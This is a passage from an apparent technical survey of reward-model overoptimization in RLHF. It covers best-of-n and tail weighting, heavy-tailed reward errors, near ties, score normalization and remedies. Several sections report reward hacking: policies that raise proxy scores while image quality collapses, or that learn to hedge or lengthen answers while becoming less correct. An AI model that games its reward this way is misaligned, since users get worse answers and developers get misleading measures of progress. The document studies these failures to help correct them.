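A cutoff is the simplest way to define the tail. It gives each response in the highest-scoring fraction d a weight of 1/d and drops the rest, for a KL divergence of log(1/d) nats. The table compares three targets at 1.84 nats in the running example, assuming a perfect reward model.

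| Target | Mean gold reward | Weight at gold reward 0 | Weight at 2 | Weight at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted policy | 1.92 | 0.16 | 7.4 | 340 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.77 | 0.0005 | 11.3 | 16 |
| Top 16 percent only | 1.52 | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The tilted policy has the highest mean but depends on enormous weights for very rare responses. Best-of-16 gains less, but its weights stay within a known limit.

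Best-of-n weights need no token probabilities. They depend only on ranks, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change them, and no normalizer is needed to remove it. But estimating u takes extra unlabelled samples for every prompt. With 100 samples, the estimate for a response at the 95th percentile is typically off by about two percentage points, which changes its weight at n = 16 by about a third. At n = 1,000, the weights depend on differences within the top 0.1 percent, which 100 samples are too few to measure.

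The ranks of the training responses are also biased, because the reward model was trained on their labels. It tends to score a response too high if the response won its comparison through a labeller's mistake. Developers can avoid this by splitting the comparisons in half, fitting a reward model on each half, and using each model to rank the responses in the other half.

### Whose ranking sets the quantile

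Best-of-n selects by the proxy's ranking, so the formula must use the proxy's quantile. The winners include responses that the proxy overestimates. Suppose again that the proxy is 0.8 times the gold reward plus 0.6 times an irrelevant feature. The winners of best-of-16 have a mean proxy score of 1.77 but a mean gold reward of 1.41. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item.

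As with tilted weights, the refit can correct overestimates more easily than underestimates, and the difference is much larger with best-of-n. If the proxy places a response with a gold reward of 2 at the median, its weight at n = 16 is 0.0005 instead of 11.3, about 23,000 times too small. In the same case, the tilted weight at a temperature of one half was only 55 times too small. The limit on large weights doesn't help here, because the problem comes from weights that are almost zero.

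The target is also circular, like the forecast of a later policy, because refitting the reward model changes the ranking that set the weights. The earlier remedy of leaving half of the target on the starting policy also applies here, and keeps every response's weight at one half or more.

Multiplying the weights of the two responses in a pair creates a further problem. At n = 16, a pair with both responses at the top has a weight of 256, while a pair with one at the top and one at the median has a weight of 0.008. But selection mostly requires telling a top response from ordinary ones, and those comparisons get almost no weight. If the reward model overestimates a whole class of bad responses equally, that class fills the top, and comparisons within the top provide no evidence that its members are worse than the responses below.

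A better target for selection is the set of pairs that selection decides between, a winner and one of the draws it beat. Let m be the higher of the two quantiles in a pair. A winner has density n·mⁿ⁻¹, and a randomly chosen loser is spread evenly below it, with density 1/m. An ordinary pair has a higher quantile of m and a given lower one with density 2. The weight is therefore

(n/2) · mⁿ⁻².

This weight equals 1 at n = 2, as it should, and never exceeds n/2. At n = 16, a pair with one response at the top and one at the median gets a weight of 8. The formula comes from a derivation, and no published experiment seems to have fitted a reward model with either kind of weight.

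### What a larger n gains

Whether a reward model needs correcting near the top depends on what selection finds there. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe this with a calibration curve. Let Q(u) be the average gold reward of responses at proxy quantile u. The average gold reward of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1.

The gain from one more draw is

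V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ (1 − u) dQ(u).

An extra draw matters only if it beats the current best. After n draws, the chance that the current best lies below quantile u and the next draw lies above it is uⁿ(1 − u), which peaks at u = n/(n + 1). The benefit of a 17th draw therefore depends mainly on whether the curve still rises around the 94th percentile.

Gui and colleagues prove that V has no more turning points than Q. If the responses the proxy ranks higher are always better on average, a larger n never hurts. If Q rises and then falls, V has a single peak, so developers can stop increasing n once an extra draw no longer helps.

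Khalaf and colleagues earlier used the same density to argue that gold reward as a function of n either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. Their theorem covers any bounded, non-negative gold reward, which is too general. Suppose the calibration curve Q is 0 below the 90th percentile, 1 up to the 99.9th, 0 up to the 99.999th and 1 above that. The average gold reward is then 0.10 for one draw, 0.91 for the best of 100, 0.10 for the best of 10,000 and almost 1 for the best of a million. The claim holds if the calibration curve changes direction only once.

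In their experiments, gold reward rises and then falls as selection on the proxy gets stronger. In one, they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and gold reward for the highest-scoring responses. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5 percent, plain best-of-n did noticeably worse from about n = 50 than a softer rule that picks each draw with a probability that rises with its score. The tuned soft rule gained about 10 percent. The gap's appearance near n = 50 fits the formula, since 92 percent of winners then come from the top 5 percent. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, finds the best n or softness but needs gold rewards for a sample of responses.

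A defect near the top can also go unnoticed until n is large. Gui and colleagues prove that if two calibration curves agree except in the top share d, their values of V(n) differ by at most the range of the gold reward times 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, the chance that at least one draw lands in that share. For a defect in the top 0.1 percent, this bound is 1.6 percent of the range at n = 16 and 63 percent at n = 1,000. The defect is therefore hard to detect until n is near 1/d. No test on 32 responses per prompt can rule out a failure at n = 1,000, and refitting a reward model for n = 16 does almost nothing to make it accurate in the region that n = 1,000 would search.

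### Light and heavy tails

The shape of the reward model's error distribution determines what happens at very large n. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) first studied this for training with a KL penalty. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

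The construction moves a small amount of probability to responses with very high proxy rewards. Suppose the probability of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³. A policy that gives probability 0.001 to responses above 1,000 raises the average reward by more than a point, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. Under a standard normal distribution, the same move would require about 500 nats. If the high rewards come from errors, the policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with little KL penalty and be no better than the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues also model optimization as keeping only responses above a threshold, which is equivalent to targeting the tail with a hard cutoff. As the threshold rises, the average gold reward returns to its starting value if the errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if they are independent and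 light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of ordinary responses from a 7-billion-parameter chat model looked roughly normal. Scores of random text were normal for one reward model and ambiguous for the other. A search for high-scoring nonsense found little to exploit. Producing the best sequence 1 percent of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.02 points. Gao and colleagues had nevertheless seen overoptimization in reward models. Light-tailed errors that are independent of the gold reward cannot explain this, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the gold reward.

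Gui and colleagues work out the tail regimes for best-of-n when gold rewards have an upper limit and errors are independent of them. A very high score can come from a good response or from a large error. Crediting the response with one more point of gold reward saves one point of error. What matters is how much more likely the smaller error is:

- With normal errors, the advantage of the smaller error keeps growing with the score. The top responses approach the best possible gold reward, and a larger n never hurts.
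- With Laplace errors, whose probability falls by a constant factor per point, the advantage stays fixed and the gains level off. If half of all responses are correct, a correct one scores a point more, and errors have scale 1, then the top responses are correct 73 percent of the time, however large n is.
- With heavy-tailed errors, the advantage vanishes. An extreme score then contains no information about quality, and selection ends up no better than a random draw. For a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed shape, the best n in the same setting is 11.

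Their simulations, with n up to 512, matched these predictions. Better correlation between proxy and gold reward delayed and reduced the decline under heavy tails, but did not remove it.

Independence matters more than the tail. If the errors are normal but their spread is largest for the worst responses, the highest scores come from the worst responses, and selection can end up below random choice. In one simulation of this kind, gold reward declined although the reward model ranked pairs correctly 83 percent of the time. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach a similar result for questions with correct and incorrect answers. If both groups have normal scores, the correct ones with the higher mean μ and the incorrect ones with the wider spread σ, then the best incorrect score catches up with the best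 correct score near

n = exp[(μ_correct − μ_incorrect)² / (2 (σ_incorrect − σ_correct)²)].

The crossover comes at about 260 draws when the lead is one point and the spread is 0.3 wider, and at about 7 draws when the spread is 0.5 wider. The formula only approximates this crossover, and the best n may differ from it. Yano and colleagues estimate the two groups without labels by fitting a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and assuming that the higher one is the correct group. That assumption fails when the reward model gives higher scores to a type of wrong answer.

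In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate how heavy the upper tail of the score distribution is, using only the scores. Their method selects aggressively when the tail is light and cautiously when it is heavy. They report gains over fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

### What real reward models do at the top

Gui and colleagues also tested real reward models on data from PPE, a public benchmark with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. They tested 65 pairings of 13 reward models, all from 2024 or earlier, with five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Their tail statistic is the share of correct responses among the four highest-scoring ones, minus the share among all 32. A negative value means the four highest-scoring responses are correct less often than average.

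Six of the 65 were negative, all in code generation on MBPP+, a set of Python problems. Several of the losses from best-of-32 were large.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Ranking accuracy | Tail statistic | Best n | Correctness lost at n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | −0.014 | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.4% | −0.028 | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | −0.039 | 1 | 4.5 points |
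| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | −0.068 | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | −0.114 | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | −0.157 | 1 | 16.5 points |

Only Eurus showed a statistically supported rise and fall. Four of the six did best at n = 1, so any selection made the answers worse. These four also ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, so their errors ran throughout the ranking, and correcting only the tail would have missed most of them.

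This is why ranking accuracy predicted trouble almost as well as the tail statistic did. Gui and colleagues split each pairing's data in two, chose a limit on n from one half and checked on the other whether it raised correctness. It clearly did in nine of 130 cases. Given a random troubled case and a random untroubled one, the tail statistic rates the troubled case as riskier 98.3 percent of the time, and low ranking accuracy does so 97.2 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, does so only 35.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. This is a reason for caution about methods that rely on scores alone, though it doesn't directly test the estimator that Hsu and colleagues use. On the six bad pairings, the limit on n raised correctness by 9.2 points over best-of-32, and a softer selection rule raised it by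 as much.

The bad tail also depended on the policy. For Eurus, the statistic was +0.130 on programs written by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on those by Claude 3 Haiku, and it also changed sign between policies for the other five reward models. We may therefore learn little about the top of another policy's ranking by reweighting toward the top of the starting policy's ranking. The high-scoring wrong programs looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13 percent longer, parsed slightly more often and were more likely to have documentation.

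A controlled experiment on mathematics found only one clear failure. Four reward models scored 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems. When given the questions, none of them did significantly worse at n = 256 than at an earlier peak. When one of them, Tulu 3 8B, was given only the answers, correctness peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 points at n = 256. This failure disappeared when the researchers kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a placeholder, so the unusual format may have caused it. Evidence for failures confined to the extreme tail is thus thin at the values of n tested so far, though larger values could still expose them.

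### Whether training reaches the same tail

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can settle on a reliable but mediocre response, as in Shang and colleagues' experiments, and miss better ones that selection from the starting policy could find. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) report a severe case in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite C++ programs to run faster, with the speedup as the reward and zero for a wrong program. At the start, 74 percent of the rewrites were wrong, 23.5 percent were correct but no faster, and 2.1 percent were correct and faster. Two standard policy-gradient methods, GRPO and RLOO, learned to copy the input. More than 98 percent of their programs were correct, but the best of 1,024 attempts was no faster than the original.

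TailRL gives more weight to the high-reward tail than ordinary training, which maximizes average reward. With rewards scaled to between 0 and 1, the average reward is the integral of P(t), the probability that the policy's reward exceeds t. TailRL instead maximizes the integral of log P(t). The gradient of log P(t) is the gradient of P(t) divided by P(t), so a threshold that one response in 1,000 passes counts 1,000 times as much as in ordinary training. The gradient of the full objective equals the sum over all k ≥ 1 of the gradient of the expected best-of-k reward divided by k, so TailRL trains for best-of-k at every k at once.

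In practice, a group of N sampled responses limits the extra weight to N, the same limit as best-of-n. With groups of 16, TailRL reached an average speedup of 2.9 on the programs, and the best of 1,024 attempts averaged 7.7. On a task of clicking the right element in a screenshot, TailRL with four or eight attempts matched the success rate of RLOO with 1,024. TailRL's advantage was small where high rewards were already common.

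*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives a related rule for policies that developers will use with best-of-n sampling. It multiplies each sample's gradient by n·u^(n−1), where u is the sample's quantile. This is the best-of-n weight. Samples outside the top contribute almost nothing, so the policy learns to take risks that succeed once in n attempts.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, give a lower bound on the average reward of one response from the trained policy. If the sampled responses adequately cover what that policy does, this reward is at least the best-of-K reward of the policy that generated the samples, minus terms for the remaining training loss, the KL penalty and the limited data. In their mathematics experiments, periodically moving the KL reference to the current policy raised the average score from 33.0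 to 46.6, so a single round with a fixed reference stopped well short of what training could reach.

All of these experiments used rewards that a program can check. With a learned reward model, a rare high score can be an overestimate, and a rule that multiplies its influence by N makes the policy learn the mistake faster. The reward model's accuracy on the highest-scoring responses therefore matters more under an objective like TailRL than under ordinary training. If ordinary training has settled on a safe, mediocre response, tail weights would correct reward model errors on responses the policy never produces. Average reward doesn't show which case applies, because two policies with the same average can produce very different top responses.

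### When to use each target

Best-of-n is the right target when developers will actually select among n responses from the starting policy, either to return the best one or to train a model to imitate the winners. Beirami and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 2 did the latter. The n used for the correction should match the number of responses that will be drawn, since a reward model refitted for 16 draws has had little correction in the region that 1,000 draws would reach. The weight for pairs of winners and losers matches the choices made during selection, so it is better justified than the product of two weights.

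Best-of-n is a weaker stand-in for reinforcement learning. Developers could pick n so that its KL divergence from the initial policy equals the divergence they expect from training, but Gao and colleagues' results show that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Two policies with the same divergence can also produce different outputs. The current policy is a better-founded target if developers can measure it.

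The highest-scoring tail makes sense as a target only where labels exist. Of the 100,000 pairs in the running example, about 2,000 include a response from the top 1 percent, and about 10 consist of two such responses. Most likely no pair has two responses from the top 0.1 percent. A cutoff this high would leave at most a handful of comparisons within the tail, and uneven weights would reduce the effective sample size further.

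New labels can fill the gap. In a common procedure, the starting policy writes N responses, a labeller picks the best one, and the developers pair it with another response from the same set. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derive what a reward model learns from such data. Let F be a response's quantile by gold reward. If the rejected response is an independent draw from the starting policy, the Bradley-Terry fit converges to

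R = (N − 1) · log F, plus a constant.

The learned reward ranks responses correctly, but its scale depends on their quantiles, not on how much better one response is than another. At N = 16, the median and the 90th percentile are 8.8 points apart, while the 99th and 99.9th percentiles are only 0.14 apart. These data therefore separate good responses from ordinary ones but do little to separate the very best from other excellent ones.

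Pairing the best response with the worst one from an independent set changes the fit to (N − 1) · log(F / (1 − F)), which puts the same two top responses 35 points apart. This assumes unlimited data, whereas a finite dataset contains few direct comparisons between responses of similar quality. Pukdee and colleagues show that, in general, a larger N widens margins but leaves fewer direct comparisons between responses in the middle. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating responses is the main cost. The margin between two responses also grows with the probability that the starting policy gives to responses between them, so developers can widen an important margin by generating more responses of intermediate quality.

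This procedure avoids the circularity of proxy quantiles because the labeller decides which response is best. It only works for small n, though, since no one will read 1,000 answers to a prompt. To label the top 0.1 percent, developers would have to use the proxy to make a shortlist. Labelling the shortlist would catch responses that the proxy overestimates but miss good ones that it left out, so developers should also label some responses drawn at random.

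## Near ties, and why reweighting single responses can miss them

Weighting each pair by the product of its two responses' probability ratios makes the old comparisons resemble independent pairs of responses from the target, and the match is exact on average. But the product can only change how often each response appears, so choosing the distribution of single responses also fixes how often two responses are nearly equal. Policy updates and best-of-n selection often depend on pairs of good, nearly equal responses, and these pairs contribute little to the reward model's loss.

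### How common near ties become

In the running example, 11 percent of independent pairs have gold rewards within 0.2 of each other. Training tends to make a policy's responses more alike. If the standard deviation of their gold rewards falls from 1 to 0.3, that share rises to 36 percent, and the average gap in gold reward between two responses falls from 1.13 to 0.34.

The same reward model then ranks responses less accurately. For example, the earlier reward model that adds half a point for each standard deviation of length ranks 85 percent of pairs correctly when gold rewards have a spread of 1. When the spread is 0.3 and lengths vary as much as before, it ranks only 67 percent correctly, because length differences now outweigh most quality differences.

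Best-of-n selection also depends on close pairs. With n = 16, the best response leads the runner-up by 0.48 on average, and the lead is below 0.2 in 31 percent of groups. Weighting each response for best-of-16 and multiplying the weights does not reproduce these pairs. It gives two winners from separate groups, which differ by 0.61 on average. To target a winner and its own runner-up, let v be the lower of the two quantiles in a pair. The weight is then

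(n(n − 1)/2) · vⁿ⁻².

At n = 16, this weight is 120 when both responses are at the top and 0.007 when one is at the top and the other at the median. No product of two single-response weights can equal it, because it depends on which response is worse. The weight comes from a derivation, and it has the same practical problem as the other top-heavy weights: old data contain few of the pairs it emphasizes. In the running example, roughly 50 pairs have both gold rewards above 2, and only about 20 of those have rewards within 0.2 of each other.

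### What the labels say about a near tie

Ordering a near tie wrongly barely raises the Bradley-Terry loss. If two gold rewards differ by d and the reward model predicts the same gap in the wrong direction, the expected loss rises by

d · tanh(d/2),

which is 0.02 nats for a gap of 0.2 and 1.52 nats for a gap of 2. A fit that must trade one error against the other will therefore almost always sacrifice the near tie.

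The loss still corrects small score errors more strongly when two responses have close scores, about 2.4 times as strongly at a gap of 0.2 as at a gap of 2. Reversing a gap of 0.2 adds little to the loss because it takes a score error of only 0.4 points, whereas reversing a gap of 2 takes an error of 4 points.

Labels also give little evidence about which of two nearly tied responses is better. At a gap of 0.2, a labeller picks the better response 55 percent of the time. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of the share of votes among m independent labels as p(1 − p)/m, where p is the true preference probability. By that formula, it takes 383 labels for a 95 percent interval around the expected share to exclude an even split. At a gap of 2, the majority of three labels is right 96 percent of the time.

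The figure of 383 applies to a pair judged in isolation. A reward model also learns from other comparisons, and if it is wrong about the effect of length, 100,000 ordinary pairs may contain plenty of evidence about that effect. But the model must be flexible enough to use the evidence. Otherwise, the fit will favor pairs with larger gaps.

### Measurements on close pairs

Reward models do worse on close pairs in some domains. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) sorted pairs of speech recordings by the difference in their average listener ratings. Even the best model misranked at least 40 percent of the closest pairs, and errors fell markedly as the gap widened. The robotics reward model in *Rewarding DINO* (2026) did better, with accuracy above 80 percent for gaps between 0.06 and 0.7 on a normalized scale. Its true rewards were computed exactly by a formula, so even pairs with small gaps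 had clean labels. This suggests that noisy labels cause part of the difficulty, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

People are inconsistent on close calls too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants make the same comparisons in two sessions. They favored the same response again in 73.9 percent of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6 percent where they had called it slightly better. There were only 75 comparisons in total, so the difference could be chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.2 would give a repeat rate of 50.5 percent, so even the "slight" preferences may mostly reflect larger gaps.

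*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) compares annotators in the public HelpSteer3 dataset with one another. When the other annotators of a pair agreed on a weak preference, the remaining annotator sided with them 96.35 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for stronger preferences. These high rates depend on requiring the others to agree, which removes the most contested pairs.

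Reward models give different scores to many equally good responses. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming a winner at Wimbledon 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, scored slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8.

They then tested four reward models on the part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark that contains ties. The models scored good answers above bad ones in 93 to 99 percent of pairs. But they scored only 35 to 45 percent of pairs of equally good answers as equal, even when differences of up to a tenth of the spread in scores counted as ties. The test counts all wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad, so it probably overstates the problem somewhat. Ordinary benchmarks hardly measure this problem, since most treat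 one response as always better.

Choosing the best of several responses is also harder than ranking one pair. On a video benchmark in *You Only Judge Once* (2026), Skywork-VL-Reward ranked 74.4 percent of pairs correctly but picked the best candidate only 46.7 percent of the time. Some drop is unavoidable because the best candidate has to outscore all the others.

### How normalization enlarges small differences

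A reward model's error on a near tie would matter little if policy updates were proportional to score differences. Many training methods break this proportionality. GRPO draws a group of responses to each prompt and computes

advantage = (score − group average) / (group standard deviation).

Scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 produce normalized advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6 produce the same values, so the policy gets an equally strong push whether the responses are nearly tied or far apart. PPO implementations usually normalize over a batch of many prompts, which preserves differences between prompts but still enlarges small gaps when scores are close across the whole batch.

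Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the resulting signal an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with groups of eight images per prompt. With HPSv2 as the reward model, scores kept rising while image quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2 gave more tightly bunched scores and training with it failed earlier, which fits the explanation, but two reward models are too few to establish it.

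Their derivation shows that the gradient contains a factor of one over the group's standard deviation, and they conclude that the gradient grows as scores bunch together. That overstates the effect. The differences from the average shrink in the same proportion, so normalization makes tight groups count only as much as wide ones.

Wang and colleagues address this by replacing scores with win rates. A second model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This scored 69.46 on their own benchmark, compared with 63.62 for training on UnifiedReward scores. They also tested win rates computed from the UnifiedReward scores, so that only the objective changed. That scored 64.32, a gain of 0.70 points compared with 5.84 for the full method. It also made the dark style much less pronounced, so changing the objective did help, but most of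 the measured gain came with the different reward model.

Win rates limit the effect of an extreme score, but they do not solve the near-tie problem in general because they discard how close two scores are. If eight scores contain no exact ties, their win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, whether the scores differ by a hundredth of a point or by ten. A pairwise model that must always choose a winner has the same limitation.

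### Why a perfect ranking can still teach slowly

Without normalization, bunched scores cause the opposite problem, because the policy barely moves. Each update depends on the covariance between the scores and the gradient, which has to be small if the scores hardly vary. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a bound on training time. Reward variance is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

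(average reward variance under the initial policy)^(−1/3).

The bound applies to both proxy and gold reward. Under it, a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold. The theorem covers language models that generate text token by token, but it assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and its constant depends on the network.

Accuracy does not appear in the bound. Razin and colleagues also proved, for a simpler policy with one adjustable number per response, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a reward model that ranks responses perfectly but gives almost the same score to every response the policy is likely to produce. Training can be much faster with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but clearly separates one good response from the rest.

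They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with ArmoRM as the gold reward. Five reward models learned from different mixtures of responses from the initial policy and UltraFeedback, all labelled by ArmoRM. Another reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed the differences between scores. The researchers put all the reward models on the same overall scale before comparing them.

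| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

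The compressed reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, a learned proxy even did better than the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. It correlated most strongly, at 0.94, with the average of the two. The negative correlation partly reflects the choice of reward models, since both perfectly accurate ones had low variance. With longer training, the gold reward from training on proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

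The table also supports matching the data to the policy being trained. Comparisons from that policy gave higher accuracy on its responses than comparisons from other models did, and twice the reward variance. But the researchers used fresh labels, so the table doesn't show that importance weights would have the same effect.

Compressed scores do not harm best-of-n, which uses only their order. Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model can do better for best-of-n than one that ranks every pair correctly. A reward model can therefore be ideal for best-of-n but poor for policy-gradient training.

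Multiplying all the scores by a constant is not a reliable way to speed up training. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this didn't change their results, and they suggest it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples. GRPO's normalization has the same risk because it rescales every group automatically.

### What a wrongly ordered near tie costs

One objection to this concern is that two nearly equal responses are nearly interchangeable. If the reward model in best-of-16 swaps the winner and runner-up whenever they are within 0.2 of each other and makes no other mistakes, the average loss is 0.03 points of gold reward, out of a gain of 1.77. Random errors should also largely cancel over a training run, since errors uncorrelated with the gradient make the updates noisier without changing their average direction.

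An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this. When they flipped 10 percent of their pairwise judgements at random during training, the benchmark score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the 63.62 they got by training on scores.

The objection is much weaker for systematic errors. If each of 400 updates moves length by 0.01 in a random direction, the total change is typically about 0.2, but it is 4 if they all move it in the same direction. The policy need not gain anything from the error on any single pair, because the preferred feature recurs across many pairs.

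Systematic errors also gain influence as quality differences shrink. In the length-bonus example, suppose training tilts the policy by half a nat of KL divergence. When gold rewards have a spread of 1, this raises the gold reward by 0.89 points and length by 0.45 standard deviations. When the spread is 0.3, the same half nat raises the gold reward by only 0.15 points and length by 0.86 standard deviations. Late training would then mostly make answers longer, and any harm from excessive length would grow.

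Viswanathan and colleagues created this situation on purpose. Most of the pairs they used to train reward models compared a correct answer with an incorrect one. In the rest, both answers were equally correct or equally incorrect, and the label favored the one with hedging words such as "possibly". With 20 percent hedging pairs, the policy first improved at the task, then hedged more and more while its answers became less correct. With 10 percent, continued training still reduced correctness, but by less.

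Their theory shows why an ordinary accuracy test can miss such a bias. Suppose quality comes in discrete levels and the reward model's errors are always smaller than half the distance between levels. The model then ranks every pair of unequal quality correctly. But if the errors are uniformly distributed up to that limit, 81 percent of pairs of equally good responses differ in score by more than a tenth of the distance between levels, and the policy can learn whichever feature causes the difference.

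Training data can also create these biases. If independent labellers compare two equally good answers, their votes split evenly and the best-fitting score gap is zero. A label that consistently favors one answer teaches the reward model a false gap. *The Flip Side of RLHF* gives an example from a comparison method that trains a reward model on its own highest- and lowest-scoring responses. That method paired "Color cinematography" (7.469) with "Color motion-picture photography" (7.719), two wordings of the same correct answer, and pushed their scores further apart. The paper's own method would put both answers on the same side of a learned baseline, so neither would be trained against the other.

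The overall harm therefore depends on what causes the errors. Developers can tolerate random mistakes on near ties, but a consistent preference for length, hedging or style is worth correcting even if it never changes the outcome when one response is clearly better.

### Remedies

Developers can multiply each pair's importance weight by a factor that rises as the score gap shrinks. A pair with a 0.2-point gap needs a factor of 76 for its reversal to add as much to the expected loss as the reversal of a 2-point gap. But nearly half of the labels on such pairs favor the worse response, so the factor mostly amplifies noise. The factor must also depend only on the two responses, because a weight that depends on the label changes the preference probabilities the model learns.

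The gap between two responses' proxy scores is an imperfect guide to near ties. With the length bonus, two equally good responses whose lengths differ by two standard deviations get scores one point apart, so a rule that selects pairs with small proxy gaps misses the pairs that would reveal the bias.

Some results favor the opposite approach. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a small language model to label comparisons for a larger one. Training on the 30 percent of pairs that the small model labelled most confidently gave an average gold reward accuracy of 70.0 percent, compared with 66.7 percent when training on all pairs. The experiment tested weak labels rather than importance weights, but it is a reason to be cautious about emphasizing the pairs with the least reliable labels.

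A margin loss subtracts a margin m from the score difference in the Bradley-Terry loss, so the preferred response needs a larger score difference to reach the same loss. With unlimited labels and m = 1, a true gap of 0.2 is learned as 0.37 and a true gap of 2 as 2.88. A constant margin keeps the order of every pair but enlarges small gaps proportionally more than large ones, so it could raise reward variance, though it does not help identify the better response.

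In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 rate how much better each preferred response was and used the ratings as margins. Accuracy rose from 64.3 to 65.6 percent on the GPT-4-rated data and from 60.8 to 61.7 percent on the ordinary test set. They also proposed a version without ratings, which uses the average score gap in a training batch as the margin for every pair whose gap is below that average. This pushes apart all pairs with small gaps, including real ties, so it could teach the model false differences.

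Khorasani and colleagues point out that preference probabilities alone cannot distinguish a small quality gap from a prompt on which labellers disagree a lot. They therefore learn a noise scale for each prompt and combine it with margins based on preference strength. Their method trains the policy without a separate reward model. On 800 prompts, it beat a version with a constant scale 57.7 percent of the time, according to an automated judge. They acknowledge that it is unknown whether the learned scale measures true disagreement.

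Top-weighted ranking losses use a ranked list of responses instead of separate pairs. *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards* (2026) gives formulas for three of them. RankNet adds up the Bradley-Terry loss over all ordered pairs, so it doesn't emphasize the top. ListNet turns the true and predicted scores into probabilities and compares the two distributions. For true scores of 2.0, 1.8, 0 and −1, ListNet puts 91 percent of the probability on the top two, but swapping their predicted scores raises the loss by only 0.018 nats, about the same as in the Bradley-Terry loss.

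LambdaRank multiplies each pair's gradient by how much swapping the two responses would change a ranking measure that gives more credit to higher positions. If credit is proportional to the score, swapping responses scored 2.0 and 1.8 in the first two positions changes the measure by 0.074 before normalization, while swapping responses scored 2.0 and 0 in positions one and three changes it by 1.0. LambdaRank therefore emphasizes the top of the list but still gives little weight to near ties there. It also needs graded labels, which ordinary comparisons lack.

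Labelling more near ties can add information that reweighting existing labels cannot. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one label on a near tie gives about 2.4 times as much information about the score gap as a label on a pair 2 points apart, although determining the sign of a small gap still takes many labels. Near ties are most useful when the responses differ in a suspected source of bias, such as length in two equally good answers, because many pairs then provide evidence about the same feature. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) studies which pairs to label. It evaluates the resulting reward models partly by how well they select among eight responses, which tests the top of the ranking more directly than accuracy on random pairs.

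Labelling the same pair several times shows whether labellers are truly split, but it takes many labels. The 383 labels needed to settle the order of one pair with a 0.2 gap could instead cover 383 different pairs once each. Repetition makes more sense for a small test set than for a whole training set.

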